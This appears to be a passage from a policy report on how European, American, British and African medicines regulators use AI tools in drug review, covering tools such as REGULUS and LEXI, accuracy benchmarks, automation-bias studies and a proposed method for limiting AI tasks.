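M-RECON ranks documents and does not generate text. It cuts the company's document and each guideline into overlapping chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between each pair of chunks. The overall score is the average of the best matches, counting as many matches as there are chunks in the shorter document. Doyle finds the results most valuable for inexperienced reviewers and those who work across several disease areas. These reviewers are also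 the least likely to notice a missing guideline. Because the search starts from the company's document, the company's wording probably affects which guidelines rank highest.

REGULUS is the generative part of the toolbox. It runs on the MPA's own systems and uses open-weight models, which an agency can download and host itself. One of its three assistants is a general chatbot for tasks such as explaining a scientific concept or listing the action points in a long email.

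The document assistant accepts up to 100,000 tokens, which is about 75,000 words or perhaps 200 pages. A typical application is far longer, so the reviewer has to choose what to upload. Doyle suggests using it to summarise a document, or to compare two documents for how well they conform or for their "pros- and cons". Whether a trial protocol conforms to a guideline can be a scientific judgement, and a list of advantages and drawbacks is nearly a conclusion.

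The regulatory assistant uses RAG to answer questions from a database of EU and US rules. Doyle calls it "great" for finding information in specific documents but "not good for horizontal comparisons". This is probably because RAG retrieves only the passages that best match the question. A few passages are enough to find what one guideline requires of a liver safety study, but comparing that requirement across all cancer guidelines takes passages from every one of them.

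Doyle's slides contain better advice on choosing tasks than the 2024 principles do. Doyle advises staff to look for uses where a result that is "90% right" is a good start, and to avoid those with a 10% risk of catastrophic failure. Drafting a letter suits this test, because the person who edits it can see the bad sentences. Listing serious liver cases does not, because a list with 18 of the 20 cases is 90% right but gives no sign that two are missing. Doyle also tells staff to review output for mistakes that make it "incorrect or incomplete", which covers omissions, while veracity, reliability and fairness do not.

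RADAR goes furthest towards analysis. Gabriel Westman, who leads the MPA's AI work, described it as a tool for quickly analysing raw trial data without coding. He added that such analysis needs biostatistical and clinical experts to work closely together. But with no coding needed, a medical officer no longer has to explain to a statistician what to count, so the two have one less reason to meet.

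The toolbox protects confidentiality through encryption, restricted access and immediate deletion of uploads. Doyle therefore considers it safe to use unpublished application documents and assessment reports to start an M-RECON search. Because uploads are deleted, the agency can later check what a reviewer asked REGULUS to summarise only if the reviewer kept a copy.

### A catalogue of tools and a library of prompts

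In 2025 the steering group adopted a Network AI Tools framework and a catalogue, so that agencies can see and reuse each other's tools. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the kinds of use it covers, from searching regulatory documents and writing minutes to sorting reports of side effects and finding confidential information in files. The steering group scheduled the framework to take effect in the last quarter of 2026, with an update in early 2028.

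A catalogue of tools does not specify which uses are permitted. REGULUS might be a single entry, but a reviewer can use it to tidy up an email or to summarise the deaths in a trial. The catalogue could become a basis for setting limits on use if each entry also named the tasks for which an agency had tested the tool.

The steering group also held workshops where national agencies proposed 61 use cases. The EMA sorts them into drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, retrieving information, and a mixed group of others. The steering group will implement only those it prioritises. The EMA is separately exploring more than 100 uses of its own. In the *Introduction* to the agency's 2025 annual report, Emer Cooke mentioned support in drafting assessment reports as one of them. The CHMP bases its opinions on those reports, so this use needs a limit more than most.

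The plan for drafting, summarising and quality assurance is a collection of "validated and reusable prompts". The 2024 principles describe a stricter version called a locked prompt. The developer writes the instruction, and the user supplies the data but cannot change the wording. The example is an application that summarises committee notes in a set format, where only the notes change from one meeting to the next.

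A locked prompt prevents uses of a tool that a written warning can only discourage. Suppose the prompt is "List every patient whose liver enzymes exceeded three times the upper limit of normal, with the page number for each." A reviewer can't use that application to ask whether the drug is safe for the liver. The agency can also test the application before anyone relies on it, using trial reports in which experts have already found every case, including some that appear only in a patient narrative. Nobody can test an open chatbot this way, because every user asks it something different.

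Whoever writes the prompt makes some of the reviewer's judgements in advance, here the cutoff of three times the upper limit, as with the FDA's fixed medical queries. The test result holds only for the model and kind of document tested, so a new model version requires another test. A reusable prompt gives less protection than a locked one, because staff who copy it from a shared library into a chatbot can add "keep it brief" and get a sentence about a few patients instead of a list of nine.

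The EMA has not said whether the network's prompts will be locked. A "Prompt Community" of staff from across the network is supposed to help develop them. The steering group scheduled its pilot for the first three quarters of 2026 but was still discussing how to plan it in mid-April, according to the agenda in EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). The EMA's list of gaps in current research includes model validation and audit frameworks for the AI tools that regulators use in assessment.

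### The ten principles with the FDA

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. The principles cover the use of AI to generate and monitor evidence on medicines, and are not rules for the agencies' own reviewers. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) describes them as a foundation for medicine developers and for companies that apply for or hold an authorisation. For regulators, they are a "compass" to use when guiding companies and academics.

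In McGhee's summary, Hamann said the principles require AI to support human judgement, not replace it. They also require controls proportionate to the risk and an explicit statement of the context of use, meaning what the system is for. Other principles cover standards, expertise, data, model design, testing, maintenance and clear information for users. Hamann said the two agencies had deliberately kept the principles general so that they would last.

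"Support, not replace" is a weak limit in a drug review, because a summary can support a reviewer's judgement and still largely determine it, as the summary of three liver cases did. Requiring a stated context of use would be a stronger limit. A company that uses AI to score liver biopsies has to say what the score is for, and an agency could do the same for each of its review tools by naming the task, the documents and what the reviewer may do with the output. The documentation requirement would also be useful in a drug review. According to a summary by the trade publisher Becaris Publishing, the principles state that records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions should be traceable, and a colleague would need such records to find out why a search had missed a case.

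The EMA is not required to apply these principles to its own reviewers, but Hamann said that the agency must meet the standards it sets for industry.

### Plans for 2027 and after

In November 2026 the EMA reorganised its web pages on AI around a new hub, the *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan*. It describes four kinds of tools that European regulators are developing: for searching regulatory knowledge, for personal productivity, for automating processes, and for analysing data "to inform decision-making regarding medicines". The EMA says its governance of AI ensures clarity, transparency and predictability, in line with the EU AI Act. These governance aims do not specify which tasks a reviewer should keep rather than hand to AI.

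Analysis is likely to grow the most. EU regulators have mostly assessed the company's own analyses of its trials, and by December 2025 only 13 procedures had joined a voluntary pilot in which companies also submitted the patient-level data. The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group plans to move to systematic submission between 2026 and 2028 and to give reviewers tools for the data. Reviewers will then be able to check far more for themselves, but they will also face many more choices about which patients to include and which events to group. A tool like RADAR could make some of those choices by default.

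Hamann expects the EMA to build AI into everyday work from 2027, including "AI-assisted workflows", and says human judgement must be "structurally embedded and meaningfully exercised" in such systems. That could mean a workflow that stops until a reviewer has chosen the search terms, or one that shows what it excluded before drafting anything. The EMA has not yet published a design with such stops.

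The steering group plans to expand Scientific Explorer and deploy AI assistants in the second quarter of 2027, but not to revise the LLM principles until the third. Unless an agency writes its own list of permitted uses first, its reviewers will start using the new assistants under the 2024 version, which gives scheduling appointments as its example of a task for an AI assistant.

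## How do regulators elsewhere draw the line?

In April 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published a plan for using AI in its own assessments, four months before the EMA and the national agencies issued their principles on LLMs. Under the plan, *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), software would do the initial assessment of a marketing application by checking the documents for completeness, consistency and quality, and would give a score or a recommendation on each criterion. The agency would then need fewer people at the early stages, and its experts could concentrate on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The MHRA said it was learning from organisations in Canada, Australia and Switzerland that had taken similar approaches, but it did not name them.

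The plan relied on supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. Such a model can give a wrong score, but it cannot hallucinate a sentence because it does not write text. The MHRA was more wary of generative AI, citing "significant uncertainties around best practice".

The plan draws the line between the initial assessment and the weighing of benefits and risks. The software's work would still involve some judgement, because it would score the documents for quality as well as completeness.

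The agency also committed to following the five principles in the British government's white paper on AI. One of them is that people affected by a harmful AI decision or outcome should be able to contest it where appropriate. A company could use that principle to challenge a poor score, but only if the agency told it that software had scored its application.

An older MHRA tool uses AI in a safer role. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the agency used AI as an extra quality check on reports of suspected side effects, to make sure information in the free text also reached the coded fields that staff use to detect safety signals. It trained and validated the tool on more than 100,000 earlier reports and applied fixed rules on top. If the tool misses something, the agency loses only the benefit of a second check, whereas anything missed by a tool that does the first check alone may go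 unnoticed.

### What the MHRA has put into use

In webinar slides from January 2025, the MHRA (2025) ranked its possible uses of AI by risk, with productivity lowest, decision support in the middle and decision making highest. The agency was considering uses across the whole range, so it had not ruled out decision making at that point.

By October 2025 it had said who decides, at least for clinical trials. According to MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms*, AI flags potential issues for human review, and final decisions rest with experienced assessors. The announcement describes two tools that the agency built for applications to run a trial:

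- The Knowledge Hub helps assessors spot problems that often came up in past applications.
- The GMP Compliance Checker verifies documents on good manufacturing practice, the standards that a medicine's factory has to meet. The agency says it takes seconds instead of hours.

Neither tool scores marketing applications, which the 2024 plan had proposed. The Compliance Checker replaces the work of finding information in a submission by hand and cross-referencing it. Much of that work is presumably matching, such as checking whether a certificate covers the factory the company named, and a person can verify a match quickly. The Knowledge Hub leaves more to the assessor, who has to decide whether an old problem applies to a new trial. It could also draw attention towards familiar problems and away from new ones.

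The announcement's headline credits "AI and reforms" with cutting the average approval time for trials from 91 days to 41. The AI tools can't explain much of the drop, because the study behind the figures covered applications from September 2023 to August 2024, and the agency was still turning its prototypes into live services in January 2025. The more likely cause is that in August 2023 the agency began to match the depth of its review to each trial's risk.

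In March 2026 a spokesperson said the agency's "consistent approach" was to use AI "to augment expert judgement, not replace it", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Global regulators set out principles for safe AI across the medicines lifecycle*. The spokesperson added that the agency must assess models against their intended context of use, with clear accountability. The statement was about research programmes on AI in areas such as manufacturing and computer simulation, not a particular staff tool, and it names no task that AI may not do.

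The agency is more exact about what it expects from companies. MHRA's *Use of AI for GxP inspection responses* (2026) covers the replies companies send after an inspection, which some now draft with AI. Each reply must be accurate and verifiable, with evidence for its claims. People with the right experience must review it, and someone with authority must sign it off. Companies may state which sections involved AI, but they don't have to. Assessment reports could meet the same conditions, which would tell readers more about how the reports were produced than the word "augment" does.

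The MHRA's strategy for 2030, published in October 2026, says the agency intends to cut the time it takes to give scientific advice from 90 days to 45, and the initial assessment of some early trials to 14 days (pharmaphorum, *MHRA lays out its thinking on AI and medicines regulation*, 2026). It will also use AI to identify possible safety problems earlier (Marshall, *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*, 2026). Shorter deadlines may leave assessors less time to check an AI tool's output. An action plan on AI in medicines development is due in 2027, but it may deal mainly with companies' AI.

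### LEXI, a tool that sorts applications

The MHRA has described what a scoring tool would do, and researchers working with two African regulators have built and tested one. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, short for Linguistic Expert. It rates the quality risks of generic medicines (copies of existing drugs) for the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA).

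SAHPRA replaced an older regulator in 2018 and inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications. Between 2011 and 2017, its predecessor had taken a median of 2,092 days, or nearly six years, to authorise a new product. To clear the backlog with few staff, SAHPRA tried reading less of each generic application. An expert first scored each important property of the product from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), and the evaluation then concentrated on the risky ones. A property scored lower if SAHPRA or another trusted body had already assessed the ingredient or product. The pilot's quality assessments took 68 days, compared with a median of 272 for a full review.

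People did all of that sorting, so most of the time saved came from reading less rather than from AI. LEXI automates the scoring step. It uses RAG with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model and runs on the regulator's own systems. Each criterion has its own module, which uses a prompt the developers wrote in advance and returns a rating with an explanation and a reference to the source. The module's search keeps only the two best-matching passages. LEXI normally takes 100 to 300 characters of text around a keyword (about 50 words at most) and takes more when necessary.

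Scigenix, the South African company that developed LEXI, used 210 applications that SAHPRA had already scored by hand, 157 to build the tool and 53 to test it. In this first test, LEXI's overall rating agreed with the experts' on 80% of applications. One problem was that the model miscalculated how much active ingredient some products contained, which led it to misjudge how narrow the margin was between an effective and a harmful dose.

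After revisions, Danks and colleagues tested LEXI on 60 new applications, 30 from SAHPRA and 30 from the Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority (BoMRA). For the South African half, two assessors scored each application without seeing LEXI's answer and then settled their differences. The results were as follows:

| | SAHPRA | BoMRA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |
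| High-risk applications rated high | 11 of 11 | 20 of 21 | 31 of 32 |
| Low-risk applications rated low | 16 of 19 | 8 of 9 | 24 of 28 |

The acceptance threshold was 90% accuracy, so one more error on the South African applications would have put that group below it. Accuracy is also a poor basis for acceptance, because it counts both kinds of error equally. Four of the five errors would have given assessors some unnecessary work, but the fifth would have sent a high-risk product for a lighter review. Danks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later tests put more weight on catching high-risk cases.

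LEXI missed one of 32 high-risk applications, which is a good result, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 83.8% to 99.9%, so the true miss rate could be as high as 16%. An assessor who works from LEXI's output would also want to know how often its low ratings are wrong. One of the 25 was wrong, and in Botswana the rate was one in nine.

LEXI made some errors that don't show in its overall ratings. It rated 15 criteria for each application, or 900 in total, and got about 97% of them right. It rated only one whole application as low-risk that the experts had rated high, but it made the same mistake on at least ten individual criteria. An assessor could therefore receive an application that is correctly marked as high-risk overall but has a high-risk criterion marked as low-risk.

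Companies applying in Botswana do not have to follow the international rules for naming files, and one standard document appeared under 11 different non-standard names. As a result, LEXI did not process part of the applications properly until its developer, Scigenix, adapted it. Scigenix made these changes after seeing the files, so the Botswana result probably overstates the tool's performance a little. A third regulator could have similar trouble at first.

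LEXI took about 1.5 hours per application, 91% less than the estimated 16 hours by hand. Over 1,000 applications, that would save 14,500 hours, or about a year's work for eight assessors. The saving is uncertain because the manual time is an estimate and the 1.5 hours may not include an assessor's check of the output. It also applies only to the scoring, as assessors still evaluate the product, verify LEXI's ratings against the sources and make the final decision.

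The study did not measure how often the two experts agreed before they conferred, so it is hard to say whether LEXI is worse than a second human assessor. The study also did not test whether LEXI gives the same answer when run twice. Staff from Scigenix and both regulators are among the authors, and they call for independent tests in more countries. LEXI is still a proof of concept and has no system yet for detecting a decline in accuracy or handling incidents.

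### Why sorting is closer to judgement than searching

Suppose the active ingredient in a generic tablet dissolves poorly, and an AI tool overlooks the sentence that reports it. An assessor who used the tool only to search still has to assess solubility, and may find the sentence themselves or ask the company if the tool's answer looks incomplete. If the tool has instead rated solubility as low-risk, the assessor has a reason to move on and is less likely to catch the mistake.

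Searching gives the assessor material to read, and it belongs to the first stage of the four-stage model of automation described earlier, acquiring information. Rating an application determines how closely anyone will read it, so it amounts to selecting a decision, although that decision is about the assessor's time and not about the medicine. A rating could realistically be wrong about solubility, for example, because LEXI was least accurate on the criterion that covers it, with 52 of 60 ratings correct.

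SAHPRA could argue that its experts made the judgement when they wrote the scoring rules, and that LEXI only applies them. This is largely true for some criteria. LEXI made no errors on the three that cover whether a trusted organisation has already assessed the ingredient, the product or its bioequivalence data (evidence that the body absorbs the copy like the original). Judging how complex the manufacturing process is takes more interpretation, and LEXI was right only 90% of the time on that criterion.

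A regulator that reads every generic application in full, instead of sorting applications, may keep patients waiting years for an affordable medicine. Accepting some risk is sensible for generics, since regulators usually know the active ingredient well. The case for sorting is much weaker for a new drug, because the application contains most of what anyone knows about its harms.

An agency can also treat high and low risk ratings differently. Danks and colleagues propose escalation procedures so that high-risk applications do not get too light a review. One such rule would let LEXI mark an application as high-risk on its own but require an assessor to score every low-rated one by hand. In the test, assessors would have scored 25 applications by hand, at 16 hours each. Including LEXI's own time, the total would have been 490 hours instead of 960, about half the time, and the regulator would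 have had a second chance to catch the high-risk application that LEXI missed. If LEXI rated an application high-risk overall but wrongly marked one of its properties as safe, the rule would not catch that error.

Danks and colleagues describe LEXI as "augmenting, but not replacing, expert judgment", almost the same words that the MHRA's spokesperson used. The agencies' stated limits are more specific about who makes the final decision than about how to check the work that leads to it:

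| Agency | Tool | Tasks allowed | Tasks barred | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Scoring software (2024 plan) | Initial assessment of marketing applications | None named, but experts weigh benefits and risks | Not specified |
| MHRA | Knowledge Hub | Finding common problems from past trial applications | Final decisions | Assessors decide |
| MHRA | GMP Compliance Checker | Verifying manufacturing documents for trials | Final decisions | Assessors decide |
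| SAHPRA and BoMRA | LEXI (proof of concept) | Rating and summarising quality risks of generics | Final decisions | Expert oversight, with no set check on low ratings |

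## How reliable are the tools, and do reviewers catch their errors?

Nearly every limit regulators have stated relies on an expert checking the tool's output. How much that protects patients depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the expert notices.

### What FDA staff said about Elsa

Most public evidence on Elsa's accuracy comes from its first two months. Two days after the launch, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. A week later, *FDA Plans to Use AI to Speed Up Drug and Food Safety* (Edwards, 2025) relayed complaints that Elsa couldn't handle larger datasets and did not yet save much time.

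The most serious accounts came in July 2025, when CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reported that one source called Elsa's output "unreliable" unless staff had time to double-check it. CNN (2025) also reported that Elsa had no access to many of the documents reviewers need to judge safety and effectiveness.

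These are a few people's accounts, and none of them counted errors. The good and bad experiences may also come from different tasks. A user who wants meeting notes gives the model the source text, but a model asked for studies on a drug may have to rely only on its training.

The FDA's leaders did not really dispute the problem. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, as saying that "Elsa is no different from lots of" large language models. Makary pointed out that staff did not have to use Elsa, but that is little help to reviewers who do. In June, Al-Faruque had reported the agency's much stronger claim that Elsa cannot hallucinate if staff use it for document libraries.

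The accounts from 2025 are now well over a year old, and they are weak evidence of how often Elsa is wrong today. Elsa ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to STAT reporting cited in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Elsa 4.0 searches the agency's files differently. The FDA does not appear to have published an error rate for any version.

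### Why retrieval prevents some errors and not others

The claim about document libraries has a reasonable basis. A model without retrieval, asked for a study, can produce authors, a journal and a year that look right because real references look like that. RAG gives it real text to work from, so it has less need to invent. But an answer goes through several steps, and each can fail:

1. Software extracts the text from the files. A table in a PDF may come out as a string of numbers without its column headings.
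2. The software cuts the text into passages. A cut can separate a figure from the sentence that says which patients it covers.
3. The search picks passages for the model. A relevant one in different words may rank too low.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages. It can still misread them, for instance by giving the placebo group's figure as the drug's, or fill a gap from its training.
5. The system attaches sources. A citation can lead to a real passage that does not support the sentence.

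FDA staff and IBM measured several of these failures in a test on the agency's guidance documents. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, then tested the best, GPT-4 Turbo, at greater length. Three clinical experts scored its answers to 112 questions. About 70% were fully correct, 17% were incomplete, and 13.4% (15 answers) contained an error or nothing relevant.

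The team then traced the 15 bad answers to their causes. In eight, the search had found the wrong document or section. Three came from faulty text extraction, three from poor or confusing wording, and one was a hallucination, which the team defined as a clearly false statement that the text did not support. The claim "cannot hallucinate" was therefore slightly too strong, but its main problem is that it leaves out the other 14 errors, which are just as bad for a reviewer who relies on them.

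The tool's failure rate varied widely by type of question. It failed on one of 26 yes-or-no questions, seven of 26 that asked for a list, and four of nine whose answer was in a table. Much of the safety evidence in an application consists of lists and tables. A current system would probably do better, because the models dated from 2023 and the team limited the search to three documents per answer. But a better model alone does not fix a search that returns the wrong section.

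The tools also fairly often cite sources that don't support their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated the sources that a RAG tool cited for its answers about skin disease, and judged that only 61% of the individual citations supported the answer. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School told BioSpace that RAG might reduce hallucinations in complex tasks but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

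### How accurate are LLMs on regulatory documents?

Models do best at extracting a stated fact from a known place. In *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, an LLM extracted the approved uses of drugs from FDA labels, and its output was fully satisfactory for 96 of 100 randomly sampled sections. For the other four, it included a disease that the label only mentioned, or uses that the label did not state. *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* describes a similar result for reports by the bodies that assess medicines for health systems. A model found 59 of 60 combinations of a medicine and its use, and added three that the documents mentioned but did not assess.

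Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, tested GPT-4o on longer documents, the protocols and analysis plans of 15 trials, with a median of 178 pages. They asked for nine facts about each trial, and GPT-4o got 95% right. It placed one American trial in Japan, probably because some of the participants were of Japanese descent. For another trial, it replied that the sample size was "not explicitly found", although the protocol gave it as 34,000. The team also had the model assess the statistical plans, which is a harder task, but the evidence on this is weak because ChatGPT itself and another chatbot, Grok, graded the assessments.

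The test closest to an FDA reviewer's work is by Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*. Some of its authors work at the FDA, and agency reviewers of generic drugs helped decide which questions were worth asking. The benchmark has 17,223 questions on 700 drug labels. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, answered them under different conditions, with these average scores:

| What the model had to work from | Answer in one section | Answer across two sections |
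|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the right passages | 79% | 74% |

The models did worse when given the whole label than when given only the relevant passages from it. Accuracy also fell as labels got longer. The average label has about 7,700 tokens, or perhaps 15 pages, which is tiny compared with a drug application. Searching for the relevant passages first did not solve this, because the best search method, when allowed to return ten passages, still missed about 19% of those needed for single-section questions.

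The scores are probably too low. Another model graded the answers, and in a small sample of single-section answers it marked as correct only two-thirds of those that people considered correct. It may also have penalised models that saw the whole label for giving fuller answers than the reference, which would exaggerate the gap in the table. The benchmark is stronger evidence that finding the right passage is a bottleneck than it is that models get half of all label questions wrong.

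A more worrying result for drug review is that models often failed to give answers that were in the label. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 21% of the answerable single-section questions and 37% of those that needed two sections. Claude Opus declined less often, but it answered 23% of the questions that the label could not answer, compared with 1% for GPT-5.2. Shin and colleagues' missing sample size was the same kind of error as GPT-5.2's refusals. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was also a response of "not specified" for information that the source paper contained. A reviewer who asks about deaths and gets "none specified" could easily conclude that nobody died.

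*Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested newer models on 11,444 multiple-choice questions about American and Chinese regulation, mostly of drugs. Four models, including gpt-5.6-terra and gemini-3.6-flash, got between 83.2% and 86.4% right. They did 4 to 9 percentage points worse on questions that required comparing the two countries' rules than on questions about only one country. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the questions, since experts found material mistakes in 3.6% of a sample that had passed an automatic screen.

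There is much less evidence on summarising, partly because someone has to decide what a good summary should contain before anyone can count omissions. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which ChatGPT's summaries of drug labels were readable and informative but needed careful checks for missing safety information. The review gives no error rate. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* reports a test on patient leaflets in which the model often missed warnings about other medicines when they were in nested bullet points. The model's output always had the right format, so readers could not tell from its appearance that anything was missing.

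We found no published test of an LLM finding deficiencies in a real drug application. The closest is *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), which planted 27 defects in material for clinical research papers. One LLM with a single general prompt found 11 (41%). It found only two of the 14 defects in style and code, and nine of the other 13. Software with fixed rules found all 27, but its developers had written rules for these kinds of defect. A reviewer could not rely on such rules to find an inadequate control group, and it is hard to say whether an LLM would do better or worse at that than it did in this test.

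An agency choosing between a tool and its staff also needs to know how well people perform. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) lists two comparisons of data extraction from published research. In one, of 107 trials, people were 95.3% accurate alone and 97.9% accurate with a model's help, and the time fell from 87 minutes to 15. In the other, a conference abstract on 234 publications, AI help raised accuracy from 90.1% to 97.0% but lowered recall, the share of relevant items found, from 88.7% to 80.6%. If the second result holds up, AI can make the contents of a review more accurate but less complete.

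### What do professionals do when the AI is wrong?

Reviewers would probably check an AI draft most often by editing it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test of this kind of checking by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors each went through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

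Doctors trained to use AI were still misled by its errors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

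Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors were free to ignore the flawed advice, but it still lowered their scores, which is relevant to the FDA's assurance that using Elsa is voluntary. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

The study by Chanda and colleagues that found so many citations that didn't support their claims also compared doctors with and without AI. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the tool's answers with sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

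The harm was greatest when a source seemed to back a wrong answer. When the tool contradicted a doctor's correct answer, the doctor kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the tool's citations supported it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so those already persuaded by the tool's answer might have rated its sources more favorably. Even so, the result is a problem for agencies that tell staff to check the source, because checking helps only if reviewers read the source critically enough to see that it does not support the claim.

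*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect when pathologists used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 7% is out of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse. The pathologists changed their judgement about the 25% threshold to follow the AI 67 times, which made the result worse in 38 cases and better in 29.

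The design of the check can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating, generated by three other models, for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one made the difference. A rating from other models is also not much use if they make the same mistake.

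### Do these results apply to drug reviewers?

No experiment appears to have been published on whether drug reviewers catch these tools' errors. Reviewers very likely tend to over-rely on the tools, as people in other fields do with machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention, a limit reviewers share.

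The size of the effect is much less certain. Drug reviewers have months rather than minutes to assess an application. They can rerun an analysis or question the company, they must give written reasons, and colleagues from other disciplines read the same application, all of which should help them catch errors. Doctors may also behave differently at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared doctors' notes written with and without the chatbot's help and found no sign that the doctors had adopted its content wholesale.

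Other differences probably make a reviewer's task harder. A diagnostic case fits on a page or two, but a claim about an application may depend on tables in several trial reports. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. It also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agreed with wrong output more often.

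Experience helps, but an earlier mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests it is not enough. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The other experiments also planted errors in a large share of cases. A good review tool would be wrong much less often, so a reviewer would see long runs of correct output and might well be less alert when an error appeared.

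### How many errors does a spot check leave?

Suppose an AI summary of a trial has 400 statements, and 1% of them, or 4, are wrong. The reviewer does not have time to check every statement, so they check 80 at random. On average, those 80 contain 0.8 errors. If the reviewer spots 90% of the errors they look at, they catch an average of 0.72, and 3.28 stay in the summary.

The reviewer could instead check all 40 statements that the conclusion depends on. If errors are spread evenly, those 40 contain 0.4 errors on average, and the reviewer catches 0.36 and misses 0.04.

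| | Random fifth | All 40 key statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements checked | 80 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Errors left in the whole summary | 3.28 | 3.64 |
| Errors left among the 40 key statements | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The targeted check takes half the work and leaves slightly more errors overall, but about one-eighth as many that could change the conclusion. The random check would also miss all 4 errors about 45% of the time (0.82⁴), and the reviewer might then conclude that the summary was error-free. Random checks are still useful for estimating a tool's error rate across many summaries, which can't be done by checking only key statements.

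Both assumptions behind the 0.04 are generous. The experiments give little reason to expect a busy reader to spot 90% of errors. If the reader spotted 60%, 0.16 errors would remain among the key statements. Key statements may also be wrong more often than the rest, since they tend to combine information from several places, and the models in *FDARxBench* did worse at that. If 5% of them were wrong, the 40 key statements would contain 2 errors, and a reader who spotted 90% would still leave 0.2.

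Neither check can find what the summary left out, because both start from the 400 statements, which don't include omitted findings. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point about doctors, who have to notice that something is missing rather than correct something on the page. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the application, for example by looking in the summary for each event on the trial's full list of serious events. The choice of list matters too. A list of events labelled as liver injury would not include the fourth liver case in the earlier example, but a list of all serious events should, because the case involved a hospital stay.

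## How can an agency write a boundary that holds?

An instruction to verify AI output leaves each reviewer to decide what to verify, against which source and how thoroughly. An agency can settle these points in advance for each task, in seven steps:

1. List the tasks for which reviewers use AI or want to.
2. Rate each task by how much the AI output would influence the conclusion and how serious an error would be.
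3. Class the task as allowed, allowed under a named check, or barred.
4. Enforce the class through access rights and the design of the tool.
5. Record the use of AI in the review file.
6. Retest after any change to the model, the search or the instructions.
7. Measure whether staff keep to the rules.

No agency appears to have published a boundary built this way. The method is a proposal, but regulators already use or recommend most of its parts, often for the companies they oversee.

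### Listing tasks instead of tools

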